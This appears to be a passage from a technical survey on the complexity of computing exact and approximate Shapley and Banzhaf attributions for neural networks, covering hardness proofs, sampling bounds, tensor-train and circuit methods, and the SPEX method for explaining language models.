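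φ_x = ½ · (average over p from 0 to 1 of the probability that a random set of nodes is a clique)

where the random set includes each node with probability (1 + p)/2. For the three-node graph, this gives 29/192, or about 0.15.

The value of x thus measures how common cliques are, but for the proof to work, it must depend strongly on the size of the largest clique. Arenas and colleagues therefore replace each node with c mutually connected copies, and connect the copies of two nodes if the originals were connected. A clique of m nodes in the original graph produces at least 2^(mc) cliques in the new one. If no clique in the original graph has more than m/3 nodes, the new graph has at most 2^n · 2^(mc/3) cliques, where n is the original number of nodes.

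With c = n², the bounds on φ_x for the two kinds of graph differ by a factor of at least 2^(n²−n)/(n³ + 1). For 10 nodes, this is more than 10^24, so even an estimate wrong by a factor of a billion would show whether the graph has the large clique. The proof also assumes that at least two of the original nodes have no edges, so with 10 nodes and 100 copies of each, φ_x is below 2^−200 for both kinds of graph. An estimate of 0 is therefore correct to 60 decimal places in either case, but it doesn't show whether the graph has the large clique.

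The theorem extends to formulas whose variables are all negated, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves the Shapley values unchanged. It also extends to the corresponding ANDs of ORs, because negating a formula only reverses the signs of its Shapley values.

Arenas and colleagues consider only Shapley values, but the construction also works for Banzhaf values. At p = 1/2, each node is in the random set with probability 3/4, so

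β_x = ½ · 4^(−nc) · Σ_Y 3^|Y|

where Y runs over the cliques of the copied graph. The sum is at least 4^(mc) if the original graph has a clique of m nodes, and at most 2^n · 4^(mc/3) if no clique has more than m/3. The gap is again exponential.

### From formulas to networks

A network with one hidden layer of threshold neurons can compute any of these formulas. Each AND of two variables becomes a hidden neuron with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. Another hidden neuron passes on x, and the output neuron fires if at least one hidden neuron does. Every weight is 0 or 1, so relative approximation is hard for networks with a hidden layer even without large weights.

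*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses a similar translation for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. It encodes an AND of three-variable ORs in a binarized network with one hidden layer and concludes that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute. With an extra input that must be on, as in the earlier 3-SAT network, the encoding also rules out relative approximation.

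The clique theorem does not extend to every value function. One exception is the baseline game with an all-ones input and an all-zeros baseline, for a formula whose ANDs have at most two unnegated variables. A feature that is not a dummy changes the output either alone or together with one particular other feature, so its Shapley value is at least 1/(n(n − 1)), where n is now the number of features. Since this bound is one over a polynomial, permutation sampling achieves any fixed relative error in polynomial time, and it always returns 0 for dummies. These baseline Shapley values therefore have an FPRAS. They are still #P-hard to compute exactly, because one can find the number of cliques in the original graph by computing φ_x for several numbers of copies and solving a linear system.

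Arenas and colleagues ask whether there is a natural class of classifiers whose Shapley values are hard to compute but easy to approximate in this sense. They ask this about random inputs and leave the question open. For baseline games, the formulas in their paper are an example of such a class.

The Banzhaf value of x in the same baseline game is the number of cliques divided by the number of sets of nodes. This ratio can be exponentially small, and by the counts above, it has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. The Shapley value avoids this because it gives the smallest coalitions a combined weight that shrinks only polynomially.

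### Which of two features has the larger value?

A user who only wants to rank the inputs may not need accurate values. For a single neuron whose inputs all change from 0 to 1, sorting the inputs by weight gives a correct ranking. Replacing a member of a coalition with an input of larger weight can never lower the output, so inputs with larger weights have Shapley and Banzhaf values that are at least as large. It can still be hard to tell whether two adjacent inputs in the ranking are tied.

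Comparing one input's value in two neurons is much harder. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) proved in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* that deciding in which of two weighted voting games a player has the larger value is PP-complete, for both Shapley and Banzhaf values. PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all candidate certificates are valid, and a fast algorithm for every problem in PP could also be used to count solutions. This makes it hard to decide whether retraining has increased an input's attribution when the neuron has large weights.

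Comparing two features of the same network also becomes hard when the network has a hidden layer. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can decide which of two features has the larger Shapley value, unless NP = RP. This holds for uniformly random inputs and ORs of ANDs, each with at most three variables, none negated. These formulas translate to networks as before, with a threshold of 3 for an AND of three variables.

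The proof uses comparisons to measure a value. Let F and G be the clique formulas of two graphs with the same nodes, and consider

(F and y) or (G and x)

The input to be explained sets x and y to 0 and everything else to 1. For this input, the Shapley value of y is larger than that of x exactly when the first graph has the larger clique value (φ_x in the previous proof). Arenas and colleagues compare an unknown graph with a series of reference graphs, each made of one large clique and t isolated nodes. The clique values of the reference graphs are easy to compute, and they fall by a factor of at most three from one t to the next, until they are as small as any value the unknown graph could have. Finding the reference values just above and below the unknown one therefore gives an estimate with a relative error of at most 90%, which the earlier theorem rules out.

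Their formula for the reference values omits a small term, because it doesn't count the cliques that consist of a single isolated node when no node is fixed in advance. The corrected value is

t(n + 2)/(n(n + 1) · 2^(n+1)) + 1/((t + 1) · 2^(t+1))

and the proof works with it unchanged.

When cliques are rare in this construction, F and G are almost always true, and the formula is almost the same as "x or y". The Shapley values of x and y are therefore both close to −3/8, and sampling easily estimates each with a small relative error. But the difference between them is exponentially small, so even an FPRAS for every value would not give a correct ranking.

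An exact top-k list, the k features with the largest values, is hard to compute for the same reason. An algorithm that returned a correct list for every k would reveal the order of any two features. Letting it break ties arbitrarily doesn't make the problem easier, because the measuring procedure works however ties are broken.

### Ranking with a gap

Sampling does rank two features correctly if their values are far enough apart. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, they are in the right order. For a gap of 0.01, each estimate has to be within 0.005. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each feature, Hoeffding's inequality gives

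m ≥ (2/0.005²) · ln(2/0.025) ≈ 350,000

samples per feature when v lies between 0 and 1. At two runs per sample, that is about 1.4 million runs of the network for a single comparison.

It takes far fewer runs to estimate the difference directly. Arenas and colleagues show that φ_i − φ_j is the average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over coalitions S without i and j, where the size of S is uniform between 0 and n − 2 and all coalitions of the same size are equally likely. Each sample lies in [−1, 1], and only an error in one direction can reverse the order. About 60,000 samples, or 120,000 runs, are therefore enough for the same gap and confidence.

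The hardness theorem is consistent with this because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, and the gap between x and y in the clique construction shrinks exponentially. The theorem is about worst cases, so it gives no reason to distrust a sampled ranking whose leading features are clearly separated. However, the order of features with nearly equal estimates may be arbitrary.

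Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, analyse how this works for top-k lists. For estimators that average M samples for every feature, they assume that estimated differences are approximately normal. The probability of putting features i and j in the wrong order then depends on

√M · |φ_i − φ_j| / σ_ij

where σ_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between the two features' sampled marginal contributions. For a gap of 0.01 and σ_ij = 0.1, about 270 samples give the right order with 95% confidence. The worst-case figure of 60,000 covers differences that vary as widely as the range of v allows.

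This analysis also explains why estimators that approximate values well may be worse at ranking them. The average squared error depends only on how much each feature's own samples vary, but the ranking also depends on how the samples of different features vary together, because noise that shifts two estimates equally doesn't change which is larger. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore draw one coalition and measure what each feature adds to it or, if the feature is already a member, what the coalition loses without it. This takes n + 1 runs and gives one sample for each of the n features.

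For the neuron that fires only when all 50 inputs are on, the difference between two inputs' samples has a variance of about 0.0008 with this method's shared coalitions. The variance is 0.039 if each input gets its own independent coalition. It is 0.04 with permutation sampling, because only the last input in each order can change the output. All 50 values are equal, so there is no ranking to find, but sharing coalitions makes the tie easier to see.

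Kolpaczki and colleagues found in experiments that the best estimators for approximating all values and the best for finding the top k were not necessarily the same.

A user rarely knows the gap in advance, and if two features are tied at the boundary of the list, no number of samples will separate them. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore also use a weaker criterion, the inclusion–exclusion error, which Kariyappa and others proposed in 2024. A list has an error of at most ε if every feature on it has a value no more than ε below the true k-th largest value, and every feature left out has a value no more than ε above that value. Kariyappa and others also introduced SHAP@K, which repeatedly samples the two features, one on the current list and one off it, whose confidence intervals overlap most, and stops when no such overlap exceeds ε.

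This criterion allows additive error, so sampling can meet it even when there is no gap between the k largest values and the rest. It is enough to estimate every value to within ε/2 and take the k largest estimates. For 100 features, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the worst-case bounds are about 66 million network runs for Shapley values with permutation sampling and about 660,000 for Banzhaf values with sample reuse.

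## Which network structures make exact values computable?

Sampling cannot separate near-ties or tell an exponentially small value from zero. Exact values can do both, but there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that computes them for every network. Some networks have a structure that lets an algorithm compute exact values efficiently by handling large groups of coalitions together instead of going through all 2^n.

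### One neuron with small integer weights

Whether a threshold neuron fires depends only on the total weight of its active inputs. If the weights are small integers, many coalitions have the same total, so it is enough to count how many coalitions have each total.

Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, describe a dynamic programme that does this. For a player i, let c(w, t) be the number of coalitions of the other players with total weight w and size t. At the start there is only the empty coalition, so c(0, 0) = 1 and all other entries are 0. The algorithm then introduces the other players one at a time. Each existing coalition can either include the new player j, with weight w_j, or leave j out, so

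new c(w, t) = old c(w, t) + old c(w − w_j, t − 1)

With threshold q, player i changes the output exactly when the others' total lies between q − w_i and q − 1. Adding up those entries gives both values:

φ_i = Σ_t ( t! · (n − t − 1)! / n! ) · Σ_w c(w, t)

β_i = ( 1 / 2^(n−1) ) · Σ_t Σ_w c(w, t)

where w runs from q − w_i to q − 1. For the second input of the neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 and threshold 5, the others' total must be 3 or 4. Only the coalition containing just the first input qualifies, so φ = 1! · 2!/4! = 1/12 and β = 1/8.

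The table has about n · q entries and the algorithm updates it n times, so one Shapley value takes O(n²q) steps. The Banzhaf value doesn't depend on coalition sizes, so a table of totals is enough and the time falls to O(nq). Computing the values of all n players takes no longer than computing one, up to a constant factor, because the algorithm can build the table once with all players and then remove each player in turn by running the update backwards.

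Matsui and Matsui apply the method to the United States Electoral College of the 1990s, which had 51 players and a quota of 270. There are about 2 · 10^15 coalitions, but the table for one player has fewer than 14,000 entries. A program by Ogawa computed all the values in a few minutes on a workstation of the time. The largest state, with 54 votes, has a Shapley value of 0.108 and a Banzhaf value of 0.466. For a state with 3 votes, the values are 0.0054 and 0.023.

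The running time grows with q, not with the number of digits in q. With 40-bit weights, the table would need about a trillion columns, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness results for single neurons.

The same table works for other baseline games and other activation functions. Switching feature j from its baseline value z_j to its real value x_j changes the neuron's sum by w_j(x_j − z_j), so these changes, which may be negative, replace the weights. For a sigmoid neuron, each entry c(w, t) contributes the change in output from a sum of w to a sum of w + w_i. Sigmoid neurons with small integer weights are therefore also easy to explain exactly, up to rounding.

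### From counters to chains of matrices

A hidden layer of W neurons needs W running totals instead of one. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* analyzes this case for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are ±1.

A binarized neuron fires if at least R of its inputs match the signs of their weights, where the threshold R depends on the neuron's bias. We can check this by reading the inputs one by one and counting the matches, stopping if the count reaches R.

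We can do this counting with matrices. For R = 2, the counter has states 0, 1 and 2, and the row vector (1, 0, 0) represents state 0. For each matching input, we multiply the vector by the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which raises the counter by one until it reaches 2. For each non-matching input, we multiply by the identity matrix, which leaves the counter unchanged. Two matches turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the final vector by the column (0, 0, 1) gives the neuron's output, which is 1 if it fires and 0 otherwise.

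A function in this form is a tensor train:

f(x) = a · M_1(x_1) · M_2(x_2) ⋯ M_n(x_n) · b

Here a is a row vector, b is a column vector, and each matrix M_j depends only on input j. For a layer of W neurons, the state consists of all W counters, so the matrices have up to (R + 1)^W rows, where R is the largest firing threshold in the layer.

After the last input, the counters determine which neurons of the first hidden layer fire. There are at most 2^W firing patterns, so we can run the remaining layers once on each pattern and store the outputs in the column b. Adding layers makes these runs longer but doesn't enlarge the matrices.

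### Why multiplying the chains gives exact values

The Shapley value is a sum over all coalitions S, including those that contain i:

φ_i = Σ_S u_i(S) · v(S)

If S contains t players other than i, then u_i(S) is t!(n − t − 1)!/n! when i is in S and −t!(n − t − 1)!/n! when it is not. In a baseline game, v is a tensor train over coalitions, and the matrix for feature j is M_j(x_j) if the feature is present and M_j(z_j) if it is absent.

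The weights u_i also form a tensor train. Its state is the count t, which goes up by one whenever a feature other than i is present. The matrix for feature i is the identity if i is present and minus the identity if i is absent, and the final column contains the n possible Shapley weights. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* also stores i in the state, so one chain with n² states covers all n features. The paper's formulas count feature i as a member of the coalition, which gives wrong weights and a division by zero for the full coalition. Counting only the other features corrects this, and the theorem still holds.

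The next step combines the two chains. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole of B, and it satisfies

(A · B) ⊗ (C · D) = (A ⊗ C) · (B ⊗ D)

The product u_i(S) · v(S) is therefore a single chain. Its matrix for feature j, written K_j(1) if j is present and K_j(0) if j is absent, is the Kronecker product of the two original matrices for that feature. Since each matrix depends on only one feature, the sum over all coalitions becomes

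φ_i = a · ( K_1(0) + K_1(1) ) · ( K_2(0) + K_2(1) ) ⋯ ( K_n(0) + K_n(1) ) · b

where a and b now belong to the combined chain. Multiplying out the brackets would give one term for each of the 2^n coalitions, so the result is exact. But nobody has to multiply them out, because working from left to right takes only n multiplications of a vector by a matrix. For a single neuron, the combined state is a pair of running total and coalition size, and these multiplications fill in the same kind of table as the dynamic programme.

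For 100 features, a first hidden layer of 4 neurons and R = 10, the combined chain has about 1.5 million states. Each state leads to at most two others at each of the 100 steps, so computing one Shapley value takes around 300 million additions. Banzhaf values, which the paper leaves to future work, take about a hundredth as many, because their weights are all ±1/2^(n−1) and the chain doesn't need to track coalition size.

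Interventional values require one more chain for the data distribution, and each matrix then also averages over its feature's background values. This works for independent features, hidden Markov models and datasets, although a dataset of m rows multiplies the number of states by up to m.

The computation also runs well in parallel. Processors can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 100 features. However, the paper's bound on the number of processors grows with the fifth power of the number of features, and the paper reports no experiments.

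### Width, depth and firing thresholds

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* draws three conclusions about exact Shapley values for binarized networks:

- With one hidden layer of unlimited width, they are already #P-hard to compute.
- For any fixed width, they take polynomial time, but the power of the polynomial grows with the width.
- If both the width and the firing thresholds are small, they are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time is a factor that depends only on these two numbers times a fixed polynomial.

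The last two follow from the running time, which the paper gives as R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs. With R = 10, R^W is 10^4 at width 4 and 10^100 at width 100. If only the width is fixed, R can be as large as the number of inputs n, so R^W can reach about n^W. At width 4, that is 10^8 for 100 inputs and 10^12 for 1,000 inputs. If R is also fixed at 10, R^W stays at 10^4 for width 4, however many inputs there are.

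The table uses the more precise factor (R + 1)^W instead of R^W, because a counter that stops at R has R + 1 states. The difference matters when R = 1, as it does for the hidden neurons in the hardness proof, which are ORs of three variables and fire as soon as one input matches. For a layer of these neurons, R^W would be 1 at any width, which would wrongly suggest that exact values are easy to compute for these networks.

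| Firing threshold R | Width 4 | Width 10 | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 10 | 14,641 | about 3 · 10^10 | about 10^104 |
| 51 | about 7 million | about 10^17 | about 4 · 10^171 |

The bottom row is typical of a neuron with 101 inputs and no bias, which fires when more than half of its inputs match. Small thresholds usually have to be imposed during training. The paper cites Jia and Rinard, who did this to make binarized networks easier to verify. A threshold close to the number of inputs is just as convenient as a small one, because one can count mismatches instead of matches.

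The factor is an upper bound, and some wide networks need far fewer states. For example, two copies of the same neuron always have equal counters, so the second copy adds no states. In the worst case, though, computing exact Shapley values probably requires time exponential in the width. The hardness proof uses one hidden neuron for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, so this follows if solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of clauses, as researchers widely conjecture.

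The chain may be too long to use even when it is shorter than a full list of coalitions. With 100 inputs and R = 10, (R + 1)^W is less than 2^100 for widths up to 28, but at width 28 it is about 10^29.

Exact computation also depends on the chain shape. The paper shows that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for general tensor networks, which can connect small tensors in any pattern. For example, a two-dimensional grid can compactly represent any AND of ORs, but a chain may need exponentially large matrices to represent the same formula.

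### Real-valued networks and transformers

Binarization helps because a sum of n terms of ±1 has only n + 1 possible values. With arbitrary real weights, the 2^n coalitions can produce 2^n different sums, so an algorithm that tracks the running total may need that many states. Limiting the width doesn't solve this, since exact values are hard to compute even for a single neuron with unrestricted weights.

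Networks with small integer weights are an intermediate case. Suppose a network has 100 inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has 8-bit integer weights. Each neuron's sum then lies between −12,800 and 12,700. Two neurons have up to about 650 million combinations of sums, and four have up to about 4 · 10^17. For a fixed number of neurons, the number of combinations is polynomial in the number of inputs, but it soon becomes impractically large as neurons are added.

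The restrictions apply only to the first hidden layer. Later layers affect only the final column of the chain, so they can be wide and real-valued, provided they run quickly. Exact values are therefore computable for a real-valued network with a few binarized neurons in its first hidden layer. But all the information about the input has to pass through those few neurons, which severely limits what the network can learn.

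Rounding a trained network's weights to small integers is another option, but it changes the network. The rounded network's exact values are at best additive approximations of the original network's values, and sampling already provides such approximations.

These results offer no practical method for computing exact values for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers have real-valued weights and layers that are often thousands of neurons wide, and attention lets every token interact with many others. Exact values are also hard to compute for transformers with arbitrary weights, because a simple transformer can represent a weighted voting game. With suitable weights, an attention layer averages the tokens' votes and two ReLU units compare the average with a quota, so the transformer's attributions are those of the game.

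Width matters much less without nonlinear activations. A recurrent network that updates its hidden units by a linear rule is already a tensor train. With d hidden units, its matrices have only d + 1 rows, so computing exact Shapley values takes polynomial time at any width.

### Compiling a network into a circuit

Exact values are also computable for networks that one can rewrite as a suitable logical circuit. Arenas and colleagues prove this for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties:

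- decomposable: the inputs of an AND gate never depend on the same feature;
- deterministic: at most one input of an OR gate is 1 at any time.

With independent features, decomposability makes the inputs of each AND gate independent, so the probability that the gate outputs 1 is the product of its inputs' probabilities. Because of determinism, the probability for an OR gate is the sum of its inputs' probabilities. A NOT gate turns p into 1 − p. One pass through the circuit therefore gives its expected output, and expected outputs are enough to compute exact Shapley and Banzhaf values. Van den Broeck and colleagues' interpolation can compute Shapley values from them, but Arenas and colleagues give a more direct algorithm.

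Computing exact Shapley values becomes #P-hard if either property is missing. For example, it is #P-hard for an OR of ANDs, which is decomposable but can have several ANDs true at once. Decision trees have both properties, and so do ordered binary decision diagrams, which test the features in a fixed order and can merge branches. The result also extends from binary features to features with any finite number of values.

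Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, compile binarized networks into deterministic and decomposable circuits. They write each neuron as a logical formula that is true when enough of its inputs match its weights, and substitute the formulas layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. They then convert the result to an AND of ORs, simplify it with a solver, and use existing tools to turn it into a circuit.

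Their worked example has three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. The whole network simplifies to "at most one input is on", which as a circuit is

(not x_1 and not (x_2 and x_3)) or (x_1 and not x_2 and not x_3)

If the inputs are fair coin flips, the first part is true with probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 and the second with probability 1/8, so the expected output is 1/2. To compute the Banzhaf value of x_1 when only x_1 is on, we fix each of the other two inputs at 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise flip a coin, so each is on with probability 1/4. The expected output is then 9/16 if x_1 is on, 15/16 if it is off, and 3/4 if it is a coin flip. The Banzhaf value of x_1 is 9/16 − 3/4 = −3/16, which is negative because switching x_1 on makes it more likely that two inputs are on.

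Compiling can take a long time, but the same circuit can be used for every input to be explained. Bertossi and León tested the method on a network that classifies blocks of Californian houses as high or low value, with 13 binary features and one hidden layer of 13 neurons. They report that the circuit gave the same values as the network itself and was much faster. This is only weak evidence that the method works for larger networks, because 13 binary features have only 8,192 combinations, which are easy to enumerate in full.

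No compiler can produce the circuit in polynomial time for every binarized network unless a #P-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) describes compiling binarized networks as exponential but fixed-parameter tractable, and Bertossi and León say that the parameter is usually small. The 2023 paper also lists random forests among the models that compile efficiently. Unless P = NP, this cannot be true of all forests that decide by majority vote, because their exact Shapley values are hard to compute.

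The formula used to build a circuit can be far larger than the circuit itself. Written as an AND of ORs, the statement "at least 7 of 13 inputs match" needs 1,716 ORs, and "at least 51 of 101" needs about 2 · 10^29. Auxiliary variables would shorten the formula, but Bertossi and León avoid them because they could make the final circuit unusable for Shapley values. For the neuron with 101 inputs, a counter can replace the formula, and drawing each step of the counter as a node gives an ordered decision diagram with only about 5,000 nodes. In the same way, the W counters of a narrow network give a circuit of about n · (R + 1)^W nodes, so every binarized network of fixed width has a circuit of polynomial size.

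### Networks with few interactions

Some architectures make exact values easy by limiting how features can interact. The economist John Harsanyi showed that any coalitional game splits into interactions. The interaction I(S) is what the coalition S achieves beyond all the interactions within its smaller subsets:

I(S) = v(S) − v(none) − Σ_L I(L)

where L runs over the nonempty subsets of S other than S itself. The value v(S) is then v(none) plus the sum of all interactions within S. Each player's Shapley value is the sum of equal shares of the interactions that contain the player:

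φ_i = Σ_S I(S)/|S|, β_i = Σ_S I(S)/2^(|S|−1)

where S runs over the coalitions containing i. The Banzhaf formula holds because i completes S only if the other |S| − 1 members are already present.

The neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 has seven nonzero interactions. The first input has an interaction of +1 with each of the others, −1 with each pair of the others, and +1 with all three. The second input's Shapley value is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12. If an algorithm can list all nonzero interactions and there are only polynomially many, it can compute exact values in polynomial time.

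*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces an architecture whose hidden units represent interactions between input features. Each unit has a receptive field, the set of input features it depends on. The unit behaves like an AND, keeping its full activation if all of these features are present and dropping to 0 if any is replaced by its baseline. The network learns which units from earlier layers each unit should combine, and that unit's receptive field is the union of theirs. The output is a weighted sum of all the units.

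After one run of the network, we divide each unit's weighted activation equally among the features in its receptive field. Each feature's total is exactly its Shapley value. For n features and M units, this takes O(nM) extra steps, which Chen, Lou and colleagues consider negligible compared with running the network. We can compute exact Banzhaf values by instead giving each feature in a receptive field of size k a share of 1/2^(k−1) of the unit's weighted activation.

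A HarsanyiNet with M units can produce at most M nonzero interactions, which limits the functions it can express. For an input of all ones, an OR of 50 inputs has 2^50 − 1 nonzero interactions, because every nonempty subset has an interaction of +1 or −1. A single threshold neuron can compute this OR, but a HarsanyiNet would need about 10^15 units to match it on every coalition. The exact values also describe only the HarsanyiNet itself, so explaining an existing network this way would require replacing it.

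An earlier architecture, ShapNet, also gives exact values in a single run. According to Chen, Lou and colleagues, it allows interactions among at most k inputs, with k = 4 in practice, and takes 2^k = 16 times as much computation as an ordinary network. A deeper version can represent larger interactions but no longer guarantees exact values. They report that HarsanyiNet, which has no limit on the size of an interaction, performs significantly better than ShapNet.

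Additive models allow no interactions between features. A neural additive model applies a separate small network f_j to each feature and adds the outputs. In a game with baseline z, the Shapley and Banzhaf values of feature i are both f_i(x_i) − f_i(z_i), which takes two runs of f_i to compute. For interventional values, the average of f_i over the background data replaces f_i(z_i).

Such a model cannot represent any effect that depends on two features together. For example, if the correct output is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on, an additive score with a cutoff classifies at most three of the four cases correctly. As with logistic regression, the simple formula applies only to the sum, not to a probability computed from it with a sigmoid.

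Allowing interactions between pairs of features makes a model more flexible, and exact values remain easy to compute. Shapley and Banzhaf values both assign each feature half of its pair's interaction, so they are still equal. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, but 161,700 triples and almost 4 million groups of four. A model with larger interactions therefore has to leave out most of the possible groups to remain manageable.

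### Graph networks and receptive fields

In a graph neural network, the graph can determine which interactions are possible. Such a network might predict a property of a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each layer updates every node using its neighbours, so after L layers a node's result depends only on its receptive field, the nodes at most L steps away.

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats the nodes as players and gives absent nodes baseline features. If the network adds or averages the node outputs and then applies a linear output layer, the game is a sum of smaller games, one for each node's receptive field. Two nodes that never share a receptive field therefore cannot interact. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the complexity of computing exact Shapley values depends only on the receptive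 fields. Its algorithm, GraphSHAP-IQ, uses this structure to compute the values.

The number of coalitions to evaluate depends on how fast the receptive fields grow. In a two-layer network on a chain of 30 nodes, each receptive field has at most five nodes, so exact values require at most 30 · 2^5 = 960 coalitions instead of about a billion. If every node has four neighbours, a receptive field can contain 17 nodes after two layers, which gives about 131,000 coalitions per node, and 53 nodes after three layers, which gives about 9 · 10^15. Depth is therefore the main obstacle, and layer width affects only how long each run takes.

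According to the paper, GraphSHAP-IQ substantially reduced the complexity on several real-world datasets, and the interactions it found corresponded to chemically meaningful groups such as benzene rings. The method works on ordinary graph networks with a linear readout, so users don't have to train a special model. If the readout is nonlinear, for example because several more layers process the combined result, the game no longer splits into smaller ones and any group of nodes can interact.

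An algorithm can compute exact values without the network's weights if it can query the network and knows the graph, the number of layers and that the readout is linear. Every interaction that can be nonzero lies within some receptive field, and the algorithm can calculate it from the network's outputs on subsets of that field. The same argument applies to image networks that average the scores of small windows. It doesn't apply to most transformers, because attention can connect a token to all the preceding text within a single layer.

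## When does structure let an estimator use fewer samples?

A transformer's architecture rules out few interactions in advance, but a trained transformer may use only a small fraction of the interactions it allows. If so, an estimator can infer this structure from sampled coalitions and may need far fewer samples.

### What each interaction contributes

Any game is a sum of Harsanyi's interactions I(T), each active only when all the players in T are present. The Shapley value gives each member of T an equal share, I(T)/|T|, because every member is equally likely to arrive last in a random order and activate the interaction. The Banzhaf value gives each member I(T)/2^(|T|−1). Each member of a three-way interaction gets 1/3 of its value under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, and each member of a ten-way interaction gets 1/10 and 1/512. Large interactions therefore hardly affect Banzhaf values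 but can dominate Shapley values.

### Games with only small interactions

If no interaction has more than d members, evaluating every coalition of at most d players determines the whole game, because v(T) gives I(T) once the interactions within T's smaller subsets are known. For 100 players, this takes 5,051 evaluations if d = 2, 166,751 if d = 3 and about 79 million if d = 5. No method can determine every such game with fewer evaluations, because each evaluation gives one linear equation and there is one unknown for each coalition of at most d players.

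Computing attributions can take far fewer evaluations than determining the whole game. If all interactions involve at most two players, one order and its reverse are enough. Player i's marginal contribution in the first order is I({i}) plus its interactions with the players who came earlier. In the reverse order, it is I({i}) plus its interactions with the players who came later in the first order. The average of the two is φ_i, so 200 evaluations give the exact Shapley values of 100 players. These are also the Banzhaf values, since the two are equal in such a game.

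A similar shortcut works for interactions of up to four players. It uses e_i(p), the average contribution of i when every other player joins with probability p. An interaction T contributes I(T)·p^(|T|−1) to e_i(p), which is therefore a polynomial of degree at most 3. Simpson's rule integrates such polynomials exactly, and e_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf value, so

φ_i = ( e_i(0) + 4β_i + e_i(1) ) / 6

For the first input of the neuron with weights 4, 2, 1, 1, this gives (0 + 4 · 7/8 + 1)/6 = 3/4, as before. The two outer terms are v({i}) − v(none) and v(all) − v(all except i), and computing them for 100 players takes 202 runs. Sample reuse can estimate the Banzhaf values, and the formula multiplies their errors by 2/3. In total, about 3,150 runs are enough to estimate all 100 Shapley values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, compared with about 660,000 for permutation sampling without the assumption.

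The formula can fail badly if the assumption is wrong. For the neuron that fires only when all 50 inputs are on, the formula gives each input about 1/6 instead of 1/50. The user would notice this error because the estimates add up to more than 8, while true Shapley values add up to v(all) − v(none) = 1.

### Finding a few interactions among many

If most possible interactions are zero, an estimator doesn't need one evaluation for each. Results from compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that about s · log M random evaluations are enough to find s nonzero terms among M candidates, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. With 100 players, interactions of at most five players and s = 200, this is about 5,000 evaluations instead of 79 million.

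Sparse methods usually work with Fourier terms instead of Harsanyi interactions:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| · F(T)

Here every term is active in every coalition, and its sign depends on whether an odd or an even number of its members are present. The conversion to attributions is simple:

β_i = −2 · F({i}), φ_i = −2 · Σ_T F(T)/|T|

where T runs over the sets of odd size that contain i. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, prefer these terms because small errors in v remain small errors in F, while Harsanyi interactions can amplify them. The choice also affects which games count as sparse. One interaction among 20 players becomes about a million Fourier terms, each a million times smaller. Conversely, a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on has only two nonzero Fourier terms, but about a million Harsanyi interactions.

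The standard way to find sparse terms is the LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. It needs a list of all candidates, which is too long when there are hundreds of players and interactions of five. SPEX avoids the list by choosing its coalitions carefully:

1. It starts from 8 random coalitions and combines them in all 256 possible ways, keeping the players who appear in an odd number of the chosen coalitions.
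2. A Fourier transform of the 256 network outputs gives 256 sums. Each sum contains a random share of the terms F(T), so if few terms are large, many sums contain only one of them.
3. To identify that term, SPEX repeats the 256 runs after switching a fixed set P of players in every coalition, from absent to present or the reverse. This flips the sign of F(T) if P contains an odd number of the members of T.
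4. It subtracts the terms it has identified from all the sums and looks for further sums with a single large term.

Switching one player at a time would reveal the members of T, but would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 players. SPEX instead takes its sets P from an error-correcting code, which needs only about 5 · log₂ n repetitions to identify up to five members. It repeats the whole procedure for three independent choices of the starting coalitions, so the total is about 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂ n runs, or roughly 25,000 for 100 players and 38,000 for 1,000.

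### SPEX and ProxySPEX on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, the players were the words of a film review, up to about 2,000 of them, and the value was the score that DistilBERT, a small language model, gave to "positive". In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about a text. The players were up to 127 sentences in one task and up to about 1,000 words in the other, and the value measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer when some players were masked.

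The SPEX experiments measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in v over uniformly random coalitions that an explanation predicts, using 10,000 test coalitions per input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each player a single number, such as LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values. Methods that list all interactions up to a given size were competitive on short inputs, but their running time rose steeply with input length.

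SPEX only queries the model, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

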